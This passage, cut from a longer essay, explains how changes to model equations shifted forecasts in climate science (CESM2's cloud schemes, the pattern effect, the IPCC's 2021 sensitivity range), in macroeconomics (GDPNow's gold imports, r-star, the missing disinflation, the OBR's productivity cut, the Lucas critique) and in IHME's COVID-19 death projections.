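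Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022), in *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*, then looked for the equations responsible. They put the old cloud schemes back one at a time and reran the ice age for 100 simulated years, on a coarser grid to save computing time. They also calculated each version's sensitivity with a simplified ocean that settles quickly. The simplified ocean gives a higher figure for CESM2 than the standard experiment does, so the table's numbers can be compared with one another but not with the 5.3°C.

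| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling after 100 years | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All new cloud schemes | 9.0°C | 6.1°C |
| Old atmosphere model | 6.3°C | 3.7°C |
| Old turbulence scheme only | 8.9°C | 6.2°C |
| Old scheme for droplets and crystals only | 6.3°C | 4.3°C |
| Old ice-formation scheme only | 5.9°C | 3.8°C |
| New schemes, limit on ice crystals removed | 6.9°C | 5.0°C |
| New schemes, shorter time step | 8.2°C | 4.8°C |
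| New schemes, both changes | 6.4°C | 4.0°C |

Turbulence made almost no difference to the cooling. Restoring either the old scheme for droplets and crystals or the old ice-formation scheme removed the whole 2.7°C gap between the new atmosphere model and the old one. The two effects therefore overlap almost completely, and how much of the 2.7°C is attributed to each depends on which scheme is changed first.

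Zhu and colleagues wanted to keep the new schemes because they have a better basis in theory and had improved the simulated clouds over the Southern Ocean. They found a fault in how the new schemes worked together. The model limited the number of ice crystals in a cloud to the total from all known sources. When the developers added the new ice-formation scheme, they did not update this limit to include the crystals it produced. The scheme could therefore increase the mass of ice but not the number of crystals, so the crystals became artificially large and fell out of the clouds too quickly.

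Removing the limit lowered the sensitivity from 6.1 to 5.0°C, but it also produced far too many crystals, in places about ten times as many as aircraft and other instruments have observed. To correct this, Zhu and colleagues had the model recalculate its droplets and crystals every 75 seconds instead of every 600. With both changes, the sensitivity fell to 4.0°C. After a few further small adjustments, the recalibrated model had a sensitivity of 3.9°C in the standard quadrupling experiment, compared with 5.3°C for CESM2 as released. Much of the apparent effect of better cloud physics had come from a time step that was too long and from an outdated limit, which is closer to a coding error than to a rival theory of clouds.

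Both versions reproduce the roughly 1.1°C of warming between 1850 and 2014 about equally well. The recalibrated one warms less in response to greenhouse gases, but its aerosols also cool less through their effect on clouds. The difference in sensitivity also takes time to appear. Using only the first 20 years after the quadrupling, Zhu and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 3.2°C for the recalibrated version and 3.4°C for the original. Scientists could therefore use ice age temperatures to distinguish the two versions, but could hardly have done so with a century of thermometer readings.

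The ice age is strong evidence against CESM2 as released, but it is weaker evidence for the recalibrated model, because Zhu and colleagues chose their changes for improving the ice-age simulation. The new model therefore needs testing on another climate, such as the Eocene. Its simulated ice age is also still slightly too cold. In a 500-year run, the cooling reached 6.7°C and was heading for about 7.3°C. That run left out changes in vegetation, which would have added at least another degree of cooling.

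Other evidence points the other way. *On the links between ice nucleation, cloud phase, and climate sensitivity* describes several versions of CESM2 that treat ice formation very differently but are all constrained to agree with satellite observations. Every version had a strongly positive cloud feedback, like the original. The paper also confirms that a model fault had weakened ice formation, but adds that this made the mixture of ice and liquid more realistic. If so, the fault raised the sensitivity partly by correcting an older error, and the repair alone does not show that the lower figure is right.

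### The pattern effect

Scientists can also estimate sensitivity from observed warming, by putting measurements into N = F + λT and solving for λ. In 2013 Otto and colleagues compared 1970–2009 with the 1860s and 1870s. The world had warmed by 0.48°C, the forcing had risen by 1.21 watts per square metre and the imbalance by 0.35. They put the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at 3.44 watts per square metre.

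λ = (0.35 − 1.21) / 0.48 ≈ −1.79

sensitivity = 3.44 / 1.79 ≈ 1.9°C

The range was wide, from 0.9 to 5.0°C, but the central estimate was well below that of most climate models. Researchers wondered whether the models were too sensitive. But according to Climate Lab Book's *Reconciling estimates of climate sensitivity*, Richardson and colleagues concluded in 2016 that air temperatures worldwide had risen about 24% more than the standard HadCRUT4 record showed. In the formula above, 24% more warming would raise the estimate from 1.9 to about 2.4°C.

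Andrews, Gregory and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for Changing Temperature Patterns Increases Historical Estimates of Climate Sensitivity*, questioned the equation instead. The calculation assumes that λ will be the same in future as in the past, but λ depends on where the ocean warms, which climate scientists call the *pattern effect*. In recent decades the western tropical Pacific warmed while the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean cooled. Air sinks over the cool eastern Pacific, and low clouds form there easily. Warmth from the western Pacific spreads through the upper air across the tropics, which limits how far the air below can rise and helps low clouds persist. The extra cloud reflected sunlight and held back the warming. In climate models, the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean eventually warm as well, so this cooling effect does not last.

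To measure it, Andrews and colleagues gave eight atmosphere models the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice from 1871 to 2010. They held greenhouse gases and aerosols constant, so any change in the planet's energy balance had to come from the changing ocean surface. The average λ was −1.74. Six of the eight models also had a λ from the standard quadrupling experiment, where the same atmosphere is joined to a simulated ocean that produces its own pattern of warming, and the average there was −1.07. All six models were more sensitive to the long-term pattern than to the observed one.

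Andrews and colleagues then used the gap to correct the estimate from past warming in two ways. They multiplied the historical λ by the ratio of the two values in each model (0.62 on average) and, separately, added the difference between them (0.64 on average).

| Assumption about λ | Central estimate | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Same in past and future | 1.9°C | 0.9–5.0°C |
| Changes by a ratio | 3.2°C | 1.5–8.1°C |
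| Changes by a fixed amount | 2.7°C | 1.1–10.2°C |

The measurements of warming, forcing and imbalance are identical in all three rows, so in a four-run comparison the change in model structure would account for the entire revision. That change also weakened the evidence against high sensitivities, because the temperature record appeared to make values above 5°C unlikely only when λ was held constant.

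The size of the correction is uncertain. In 2017, Kyle Armour estimated that sensitivity was 26% higher than past warming implied, using simulations in which carbon dioxide rises steadily. Andrews and colleagues got about 67% in their models, and argued that Armour's figure was too low because his simulations lack the cooling seen in the eastern Pacific. Nic Lewis and Judith Curry had argued for a smaller effect than Armour's, and Lewis (2018) criticized the new result, stressing that it relies on climate model simulations. Andrews and colleagues replied to Lewis and Curry's earlier argument that the effect could be negligible only if clouds did not respond to the pattern of warming, or if the pattern so far were already the final one. Neither seems likely, which is a reason to expect some effect but does not establish how large it is.

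The answer also depends on which record of ocean temperatures the models receive. Long before satellites and buoys, ships measured the sea with buckets and engine intakes, and research groups fill the gaps in these measurements in different ways. A later comparison put the difference in λ at 0.70 with the record that Andrews and colleagues used and at 0.48 with another well-known record. Adding these differences to the historical λ of −1.79 gives sensitivities of about 3.2 and 2.6°C. *Better-constrained climate sensitivity when accounting for dataset dependency* (Modak and Mauritsen, 2023) therefore includes this uncertainty in its estimate. The records are still improving. *Biases in Historical SSTs Propagate to Key Metrics of Radiative Balance* (Lenssen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares a new record with one that has substantial errors in the early twentieth century, and the new one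 produced more realistic temperature trends over land.

No independent test has settled the pattern effect, because the long-term warming pattern it depends on has not happened yet. The Met Office's *Climate sensitivity on the rise?* (2018), a summary of the work for general readers, lists the credibility of the models' future patterns as an open question. As some evidence for these patterns, Andrews and colleagues cite traces of past climates that are consistent with the expected warming of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean. After 2014, parts of the eastern Pacific also warmed strongly, and estimates of λ moved closer to zero, as the theory implies. But this coincided with a large El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific, so it is limited evidence about what will happen over centuries.

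The pattern effect also makes ice ages harder to use as tests, since the ocean did not cool evenly either. In a doctoral dissertation, Cooper reconstructs the temperature patterns of the last ice age and of the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago, and uses them to narrow the estimated range of modern sensitivity. With this correction, past climates can be a better guide to the future than a simple comparison of average temperatures.

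### How the IPCC stopped reading the answer off the models

For decades, assessments of climate sensitivity relied heavily on the range that climate models produced. That range had moved upwards by the time the IPCC published its next estimate in 2021, and the IPCC no longer used it as its main guide.

The groundwork came from an assessment that Steven Sherwood and colleagues published in 2020. They used Bayes' rule to combine three kinds of evidence: individual processes such as cloud feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. Combining them helps because they have different weaknesses. Uncertainty about aerosols makes the recent warming harder to interpret but matters much less for the ice age, where the main difficulty is knowing how cold it was. Sherwood and colleagues estimated a two-in-three chance that the sensitivity lies between 2.6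 and 3.9°C.

As Flynn and Mauritsen point out, researchers still need climate models within each kind of evidence, for instance to estimate the forcing or the pattern effect. But a model's own sensitivity no longer counted as evidence in the calculation. A mistake shared by many models could still distort the result, but only through these narrower uses.

The IPCC followed a similar approach in 2021. It gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The models' average sensitivity had risen from 3.3 to 3.9°C, so an estimate based on that average would have risen by the same amount. The IPCC also gave the historical record less weight than before, particularly for ruling out high values, because of the pattern effect and the uncertainty about aerosols. Its range still narrowed because it combined the different kinds of evidence.

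This left the question of what to do with the "hot" models, whose sensitivity was higher than the other evidence supported. Early in 2020, Harvey counted at least 14 models above 4.5°C among the roughly 40 CMIP6 models then available. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist then at the Breakthrough Institute, told Harvey there was little evidence for the highest values but nobody could exclude them. Hausfather also noted that a model can be wrong about global temperature and still be good at regional rainfall or winds. Zelinka saw value in keeping a variety of models while the true sensitivity remained unknown.

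The IPCC kept the hot models but stopped treating every model's projected warming as equally credible. It adjusted its projections of global temperature using observed warming and its own estimate of climate sensitivity. For many regional effects, it looked at what the models showed at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, rather than in a given year. A hot model reaches 2°C too early but may still be useful for describing a world that is 2°C warmer. The IPCC could therefore use the rest of a model without relying on the part that failed a test. This works less well for effects such as sea level rise that depend on how long the warming has lasted.

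More recent evidence has mostly made the low end of the range look less likely. Satellites have measured the planet's energy imbalance since 2000, and it has grown considerably. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared the satellite trend from 2001 to 2023 with climate models, and found that models with low sensitivities, especially below 2.5°C, could not reproduce it. They compared absorbed sunlight and emitted heat separately, which is a stricter test than comparing only the net imbalance because errors in the two can cancel out. The result does little to rule out high sensitivities.

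The imbalance has since reached a new record. CleanTechnica's *How a record high energy imbalance is driving global warming* (2026) reports that the planet is warming by 0.27°C per decade, and that human activity had caused 1.37°C of warming by 2025, up from 1.0°C in 2017. Such figures can be put into N = F + λT without changing the equation. In the calculation by Otto and colleagues, an imbalance larger by 0.1 watts per square metre would raise the sensitivity from 1.9 to about 2.2°C if the forcing stayed the same. But the forcing may have changed too. Reducing air pollution removes aerosols, which increases the forcing and widens the imbalance even if λ has not changed. Satellites measure N, but attributing its growth to clouds or to cleaner air still depends on an estimate of the forcing.

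## Macroeconomic models: cases where the equations moved the forecast

Economists who forecast output or inflation usually get an official figure within months, so they can often compare forecasts from both the old and new equations with what happened, whereas climate scientists may wait decades to learn whether a rewritten model was an improvement. The economists' comparison has limits, because official figures also involve judgement and some quantities that economists estimate can never be observed.

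### GDPNow and the gold bars

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta makes no judgemental adjustments to GDPNow, its nowcast of US GDP growth. On 28 February 2025, its estimate of first-quarter growth fell from an annual rate of 2.3% to -1.5%. Pendered (2025), in *GDPNow*, traces much of the fall to gold imports. Owners were moving bars from foreign vaults to American ones before tariffs could apply, and monthly imports had risen from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January.

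Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending by consumers, businesses and government, then adding exports and subtracting imports. They subtract imports because the spending totals include goods made abroad. When a shop imports a television, the subtraction cancels an equal addition to consumer spending or to the shop's inventories. A gold bar held as a store of wealth never enters the spending totals, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the official figures, leaves it out of imports too. GDPNow used total goods imports, including gold, so it subtracted gold bars that weren't in the spending totals.

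Patrick Higgins, the economist who developed GDPNow, wrote a second version that excludes gold from imports and exports. The Atlanta Fed began publishing the two versions side by side on 6 March. The readings below come from its *GDPNow Estimate for 2025* (2025) and from a note by Higgins quoted in *Q1 GDP Tracking* on the economics blog Calculated Risk (2025). The first row relies on a later reconstruction, in which the two versions were nearly identical just before the January trade figures came out.

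| Data up to | Standard version | Gold-adjusted version | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | 2.3% | about 2.3% | about 0 |
| 6 March | −2.4% | −0.4% | 2.0 |
| 7 March | −1.6% | 0.4% | 2.0 |
| 24 April | −2.5% | −0.4% | 2.1 |
| 29 April | −2.7% | −1.5% | 1.2 |

Any two rows give the four runs needed to divide a revision between new data and the change in model structure. Between 6 and 7 March, a strong jobs report raised the forecasts from both versions of the model by 0.8 points, so the division is the same whichever change is applied first. The data account for 0.8 points and the structure for 2.0.

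The effect attributed to the new equations between 26 February and 6 March depends heavily on whether the data or the equations are changed first. If the data change first, they lower the forecast by 4.7 points, and the new equations then raise it by 2.0. If the equations change first, they have almost no effect, and the data lower the forecast by 2.7 points. The fault in the old equations did no harm while gold imports were small, which is probably why nobody had corrected it. Gold explains only part of the fall, because the forecast still dropped by 2.7 points in just over a week with gold removed.

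In January and February, gold imports averaged $22.2 billion a month more than in the previous quarter. According to the Atlanta Fed's *The Switch Changing Conditions behind New GDPNow Model* (2025), removing that much gold for a whole quarter would raise estimated growth by 3.6 points. The actual gap between the forecasts with and without the gold adjustment was a little over half of that, because the model implicitly assumed lower gold imports in March and its trade forecast depends only partly on the monthly trade figures.

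The two versions also used slightly different data. The Atlanta Fed's *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model* explains that the new version needs an extra series on gold and discards one category of the early trade report, industrial supplies, because that category mixes gold bars with other goods. Everything else in the two versions was the same, so the comparison still isolates the effect of the model's structure about as well as any that forecasters publish.

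The BEA first estimated a contraction of 0.3% in *Gross Domestic Product, 1st Quarter 2025 (Advance Estimate)* (2025). The final standard reading was 2.4 percentage points too low and the gold-adjusted one was 1.2 points too low, so the new equations halved the error. Private forecasts had been too high. In mid-March, Bank of America expected growth of 1.9% and Goldman Sachs expected 1.3%.

The rest of the miss had little to do with gold. The Atlanta Fed's *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025) attributes the largest error to inventories. Both versions forecast that inventories would add 0.30 points to growth, while the official figure was 2.25. Part of that figure reflected a judgement by the BEA, which had raised its March inventory data to allow for the surge in imports. One press estimate put the effect of this adjustment at 1.2 points, as large as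 the gold-adjusted version's entire error. The BEA also removed imports of silver bars, but the new GDPNow equations did not. By September it had revised the quarter's growth to −0.6%, as its *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) records.

The outcome of one quarter is weak evidence for the new equations. On 24 April the gold-adjusted forecast was −0.4%, almost exactly the official figure, but by 29 April better trade data had moved it further away. The accounting argument is much stronger, because the BEA's treatment of gold was already public and anyone who had compared it with GDPNow's equations could have justified the change before any of the gold was shipped.

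The bank normally does not change the model's code during a quarter, and had made only one earlier exception, in spring 2020. This rule makes it harder to change a model just because its forecast looks wrong. Publishing both versions kept some of that protection, because readers could still see the forecast from the old equations. The gold-adjusted version became the standard on 30 April.

Correcting the treatment of gold did not make GDPNow accurate in general. Its final growth estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 was 3.0%, but the first official figure was 1.4%, according to investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDP Now growth estimate for the 1st quarter 3.1%* (2026). Economists in a Reuters survey had also expected 3.0% on average.

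### The natural rate of interest

The *natural rate of interest*, or r-star, is the short-term interest rate, after inflation, that would prevail if the economy were at full strength and inflation were stable. Central bankers compare it with the actual rate to judge whether their policy is stimulating or restraining the economy. Nobody can observe the natural rate, but the New York Fed publishes estimates from a model by Kathryn Holston, Thomas Laubach and John Williams, the bank's president. The estimates are based on GDP, inflation and short-term interest rates.

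In the model, the natural rate depends on the trend growth rate of the economy, *g*, and on everything else that affects it, *z*:

r* = c × g + z

Both *g* and *z* drift over time. Each quarter, a procedure called the Kalman filter predicts GDP and inflation from the current estimates, compares the predictions with the published figures and moves the estimates by a fraction of the surprise:

new estimate = predicted value + gain × (observed − predicted)

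This resembles the news formula for GDP forecasts. The *gain* depends on how noisy the data are. If GDP is weaker than predicted, the model attributes some of the shortfall to temporary noise and some to lasting changes, such as a lower natural rate or lower sustainable output.

The pandemic violated two assumptions behind this calculation. The model assumes that random shocks follow a bell curve whose width never changes, but the US surprise in spring 2020 was nine to ten times the size that normally marks an outlier. The model also assumes that one quarter's shock does not help predict the next, but lockdowns and reopenings followed each other predictably.

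In May 2020, Holston, Laubach and Williams added a variable for the severity of government restrictions (*Adapting the Laubach and Williams and Holston, Laubach, and Williams Models*, 2020). Because the variable had one free parameter and, at that point, one quarter of data, it could absorb essentially the whole fall in GDP. They warned readers to discount the result. The New York Fed suspended regular estimates on 30 November 2020 and resumed them on 19 May 2023 (New York Fed, 2023).

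Holston, Laubach and Williams (2023), in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest after COVID-19*, describe two main changes to the equations:

- **Noisier data.** The model can now treat GDP and inflation as less informative during the pandemic. For the United States, it estimates that the usual size of temporary shocks was 9.0 times normal from the second quarter of 2020 to the end of that year, 1.8 times in 2021 and 1.7 times in 2022. In a simple filter with a gain of one half, noise nine times as large would cut the gain to about 1%, because the gain depends on the square of the noise. The model would then almost ignore the new figures.
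- **A temporary loss of capacity.** Government restrictions now directly lower the output that the economy can sustain. The model measures them with an index from 0 to 100, and each point takes 0.085% off US capacity. An index of 70 therefore lowers it by about 6%. Because researchers stopped collecting the index at the end of 2022, the model assumes that it declined steadily to zero by the end of 2024, which is an input projection.

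Another, smaller change was to estimate *c*, the link between growth and the natural rate, which the 2017 version had fixed at 1. The new version's estimate for the United States is 1.13.

These changes had a large effect on the estimates only for the pandemic quarters they were designed to handle. Holston and colleagues also ran the model without the changes through the end of 2022, holding its parameters at their 2019 values. Its estimates were very similar to the new ones until 2019, then swung wildly during the pandemic. By the end of 2022 the two sets were again very close, as Williams (2023) noted in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, the speech that announced the return of the estimates.

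The 2023 paper's estimates of the natural rate, both from the same run, fall slightly from 0.9% for 2019 to 0.8% for 2022. In the speech, Williams gave a rate of around 0.5% just before the pandemic, based on data through 2019. Readers who compare that number with the 2022 estimate could easily think the rate rose. Most of the difference between 0.5% and 0.9% probably comes from corrected data and re-estimated parameters, since the old and new equations give similar values for 2019.

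In *Comparing Apples to Apples* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, Sophia Cho and Williams address this problem by feeding the models the data available at each date since the mid-1990s. They used the pandemic version of the equations only where the old version did not work. Estimated this way, the natural rate rose by about a quarter of a percentage point between 2019 and 2024, to roughly 0.75%.

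The pandemic had a much larger effect on estimated capacity. At the end of 2022, the model estimated sustainable US output at about 4% below its pre-pandemic projection. The restrictions variable accounted for nearly half of the shortfall, and the rest was permanent.

The small change in the natural rate is only weak reassurance, because other reasonable equations give different estimates. Leaving out the restrictions variable lowers the US estimate for late 2022 by half a percentage point. Replacing the model's estimate of capacity with the Congressional Budget Office's makes the natural rate substantially negative for the decade before the pandemic. The latest US estimate had a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a natural rate of 0.8% can hardly be distinguished from one of zero or 2%. Holston and colleagues dropped the United Kingdom because, once the pandemic data were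 included, the link between interest rates and output became too weak for the model to work.

Critics have also faulted the pre-pandemic version of the model. In *On a Standard Method for Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (2021), Daniel Buncic argues that an error in one stage of the 2017 estimation makes *z* drift too much, which exaggerates the long decline in the natural rate. The paper also cites Michael Kiley's finding that the data contain little information about how the natural rate evolves. The 2023 version aligned the assumptions used at different stages of the estimation, but two versions that share most of their equations can both be wrong even when they agree.

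No official figure will ever show which estimate of the natural rate is right. The 2023 equations were still in use in May 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* page. That month, the St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC’s Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) found that different models and market measures give very different values for the rate, and suggested averaging them.

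### The missing disinflation

US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. Many economists expected such a deep recession to push inflation far down, perhaps below zero. Consumer price inflation excluding food and energy slowed, but its low point was 0.6% a year in October 2010, and it was above 2% in early 2012.

The expectation of falling prices came from the *Phillips curve*, the relationship between inflation and spare capacity. In a simple version, inflation falls each year by an amount proportional to the gap between unemployment and its normal level:

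inflation this year = inflation last year − slope × (unemployment − normal unemployment)

If a Phillips curve has a slope of 0.5 and unemployment is 4 points above normal, inflation falls by 2 points a year. Starting from 2%, it would reach −2% after two years. Laurence Ball and Sandeep Mazumder showed in 2011 that Phillips curves fitted to data from 1960 to 2007 predicted a larger fall in inflation than occurred. Robert Hall went further and argued that the standard theory linking inflation to slack could not explain the smaller fall.

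Central banks' larger models use a more forward-looking version. Firms that can change their prices only occasionally set them with future costs in mind, so inflation depends on the whole expected path of those costs:

inflation = slope × (discounted sum of expected real costs, now and in future)

If firms expect costs to recover, a deep slump need not cause deflation. But the best-known model of this kind, which Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published in 2007, contained no banks or borrowers in financial trouble, so it could not represent the events of autumn 2008 well.

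Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide (2015), in *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models*, added *financial frictions* to a model of the Smets and Wouters type. In the model, businesses borrow to buy capital, and lenders charge a higher premium when borrowers have little wealth of their own or look riskier. When this premium rises, investment falls, which lowers the value of capital and weakens borrowers further. The paper also let the central bank's inflation target vary over time and used survey forecasts of long-run inflation to help measure it.

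A model with financial frictions was estimated on data up to the third quarter of 2008, then given the interest rates and credit spreads of the fourth. It predicted a sharp contraction and a modest, drawn-out decline in inflation, close to what followed. It also implied that firms change their prices less often than in the version without financial frictions, so inflation responded less to the slump. The model predicted that monetary policy would stay loose enough for costs to recover, which gave firms little reason to cut prices.

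The new structure also let the model use the *credit spread*, the extra interest that riskier companies pay compared with the US government, to forecast investment and output in the coming quarters. The spread rose from about 3.5 percentage points in September 2008 to about 6 in December. These figures were public, but a model without borrowers has no equation that uses them. Even with financial frictions, the model predicted the slump only after the spread jumped. In a four-run comparison, most of the revision would therefore appear as an interaction between structure and data.

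The theory of financial frictions dates from before the crisis, so the equations were not invented to fit it. But Del Negro and colleagues chose to add this theory after they knew that the crisis had been financial. Forecasters in 2007 had several extensions to choose from and less reason to pick this one. In a later paper, Del Negro, Raiden Hasegawa and Schorfheide compared forecasts from 1992 to 2011 and found that the model with financial frictions did better in times of financial distress, which supports the mechanism, but worse in calm ones.

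Other economists explain the same inflation record differently. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko attribute the missing disinflation to households' inflation expectations, which rose with the price of oil between 2009 and 2011. Simon Gilchrist and colleagues found that firms short of cash raised their prices during the crisis while stronger competitors cut theirs. The success of the model with financial frictions shows that a forward-looking Phillips curve can be consistent with the inflation record, but it doesn't establish that the model's explanation is correct, because all these explanations account for a single episode whose outcome was already known.

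### The OBR's productivity downgrade

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts for the UK government's budgets. Its November 2025 *Economic and Fiscal Outlook* lowered the forecast for medium-term underlying productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. Productivity here means output per hour worked, and its trend is a parameter the OBR sets largely by judgement. The equations that turn growth into tax revenue stayed much the same.

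Very little of the 0.3-point cut can have come from new data. UK productivity grew by roughly 2% a year in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis and by roughly 0.5% a year afterwards. If the OBR had simply used the average of the 17 years since the crisis as its forecast, one more year with no growth would have lowered that average by about 0.03 points, a tenth of the actual cut. Recent figures also deserved less weight than usual, because response rates to the official survey of employment had fallen sharply.

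The OBR had mainly changed its view of which past period the future would resemble. As an illustration, giving the pre-crisis rate a weight of just over a half and the later rate the remainder produces a trend of 1.3%. Reducing the pre-crisis weight to one third produces a trend of 1.0%. For years the OBR had forecast a recovery in productivity that did not come, and it had already made a larger downgrade in November 2017. The evidence for the 2025 cut had been building for more than a decade, and no single data release determined when to act on it.

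The OBR estimated that the downgrade alone would reduce tax revenue by about £16 billion in 2029–30. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If growth is 0.3 percentage points lower each year for four years, the economy ends up about 1.2% smaller. With GDP at around £3.5 trillion and taxes at about 38% of it, the lost revenue is about £16 billion.

The overall forecast changed much less. Higher expected wages and prices raised projected revenue and offset the loss, while projected spending also rose. The government's main budget rule requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending. Before any new policies, the margin against that rule fell from £9.9 billion in March to £4.2 billion. Public discussion before the budget had focused on productivity, and someone who knew only about that revision would have expected the margin to disappear.

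It is too early to say whether 1.0% is a better forecast than 1.3%. After one year the two differ by 0.3% of output per hour, which is less than the usual revisions to the data.

### The Lucas critique and the reply to it

In his 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason why equations fitted to past data can fail when policy changes. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government or the central bank to do, so a relationship estimated from their past behaviour depends on the policy in force at the time.

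Suppose workers ask for pay rises that match the inflation they expect. For years the central bank has reacted slowly, so 90% of any inflation above its target has persisted into the following year, and workers have learned this. An economist who compares pay rises with the previous year's inflation finds that each extra point of inflation adds 0.9 points to pay rises. The central bank then becomes stricter, and only 20% of any excess persists. After a year with inflation 5 points above target, the economist's equation predicts an extra pay rise of 4.5 points, but workers who understand the new policy ask for only 1 extra point. They still want pay to match expected inflation, but the economist's estimate of 0.9 is now wrong.

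The missing disinflation may be partly a case of this. In the 1970s, high inflation one year usually meant high inflation the next. By 2008 the Federal Reserve had kept inflation low for two decades, and people expected it to stay near 2%. If that expectation helped keep inflation steady, a Phillips curve fitted mostly to the earlier period would exaggerate how far a recession pulls inflation down. GDPNow's trouble with gold was related, since the prospect of tariffs changed what people imported and broke a relationship that had held well enough for years.

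Lucas's remedy was to model the things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and firms' technology, and to derive behaviour from them. Economists call such models *structural*, using the word more narrowly than for any model with equations and causal links. They call a model *reduced-form* if it only describes how the observed variables have moved together. GDPNow is mostly reduced-form, while the model by Del Negro and colleagues is structural.

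The main reply is that reduced-form models often forecast just as well. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian showed in 2001 that, over the previous 15 years, Phillips curve models had forecast inflation no better than assuming that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. Structural models are not necessarily more stable either. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested several models of monetary policy for breaks and found that some forward-looking models were less stable than backward-looking ones that fitted the data better. A model built from preferences and technology can still describe them wrongly, and its parameters may then shift with policy too.

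Christopher Sims, who promoted reduced-form forecasting from 1980 onwards, also argued that true changes of policy regime are rare. Most policy decisions, such as raising interest rates by a quarter of a point, are of a familiar kind, and past behaviour already reflects how people respond to them. On this view, the Lucas critique matters most for projecting the effects of an unfamiliar policy, and much less for forecasting next quarter's GDP under familiar policies.

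Equal accuracy can also mean that neither kind of model is much use. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak examined real-time US forecasts from the 1990s and early 2000s and found that a structural model did about as well as a statistical one and the Federal Reserve's staff, but none of them predicted much. Inflation and growth were so steady in those years that there was little variation to forecast, and a test in that period could hardly have shown which equations would stay accurate in 2008.

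## Epidemic projections: new models, new data and changed assumptions about behaviour

The problem Lucas described is acute in epidemiology, because people change their behaviour within weeks when a disease spreads or a government closes schools. On 4 May 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a University of Washington research centre whose figures the White House was using, raised its projection of total US deaths from COVID-19 by 4 August from 72,433 to 134,475. The revision combined new equations, newly reported deaths and changed expectations about behaviour.

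### A curve that had to fall as fast as it rose

IHME's first model, released on 26 March, did not represent infection at all. The modellers fitted a curve to deaths in places where the epidemic had started earlier, and used it to extend each US state's own record. Their technical appendix, *CurveFit Tool and Analyses* (2020), gives the formula:

daily deaths on day t = (p × α / √π) × exp(−α² × (t − β)²)

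Here p is the eventual total (relative to population), α is the speed of the epidemic and β is the day of the peak. The date matters only through its squared distance from the peak, so deaths ten days after the peak must equal deaths ten days before it, and half of all deaths come before the peak. About 30,000 Americans had died when daily deaths peaked in mid-April. Doubling that gives 60,000, roughly what IHME was projecting at the time. (The national curve was a sum of state curves with different peaks, so the doubling is only approximate.)

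In the model, government restrictions mainly moved the curve's peak. The modellers measured how long each place had waited to impose restrictions after deaths passed a low threshold, and estimated the effect of the delay largely from Wuhan, where the first wave had already ended. They assumed that states without a full set of restrictions would soon add the rest, and that no state would lift any.

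IHME had reasons for avoiding a standard transmission model. Its researchers objected that such models assumed people mixed at random and so projected millions of US deaths, according to Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024) in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Deaths were also better recorded than cases, because tests were scarce. IHME's director, Christopher Murray, wrote in *My research team makes COVID-19 death projections* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) that the first projections from the curve put the peak on 15 April and that it came on 16 April.

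The main criticism appeared in a medical journal three weeks before IHME changed its model. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) pointed out in *Caution Warranted* that the model had "no epidemiologic basis" and assumed that restrictions worked equally well everywhere. They compared it to Farr's law, an old method that fits a bell curve to the early part of an epidemic. In 1990, two researchers used Farr's law to project a total of about 200,000 AIDS cases in the United States, but there had been more than 500,000 by late 1995. Many bell curves fit the early data about equally well but imply very different totals. IHME's projection for New York had risen from 10,243 deaths to 15,546 in three days.

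The argument for a different structure therefore did not depend on US deaths in late April, so it passes the test that the New York Fed's COVID factor failed.

IHME first tried to make its bell-shaped curve more flexible. In April the modellers began adding together 13 copies of it, with peaks two days apart, and weighting each copy to fit the data. The sum could be lopsided or have a flat top, but the last copy peaked only 12 days after the estimated peak, and from then on the curve had to fall.

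### The hybrid

The new model kept the fitted curve for the past and the next eight days, according to slides by Murray (2020), in *Potential trajectories of COVID-19*. After that, a transmission model took over. It divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered, and calculates how many move between these groups each day:

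new infections = transmission rate × susceptible share × infectious share

IHME made the future transmission rate depend on people's movements, measured from mobile phones, and on testing, temperature and population density. Forecast deaths could now fall slowly, level off or rise again after the peak, which a single bell curve does not allow.

A small change in contact can have a large effect in such a model. Suppose each infected person infects 0.9 others on average. Each round of infections is then 90% as large as the last, and all later rounds add up to nine times the current one (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ and so on). If contact increases by less than 6%, raising the average to 0.95, the later rounds add up to 19 times the current one, more than double the earlier total.

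### What caused the increase

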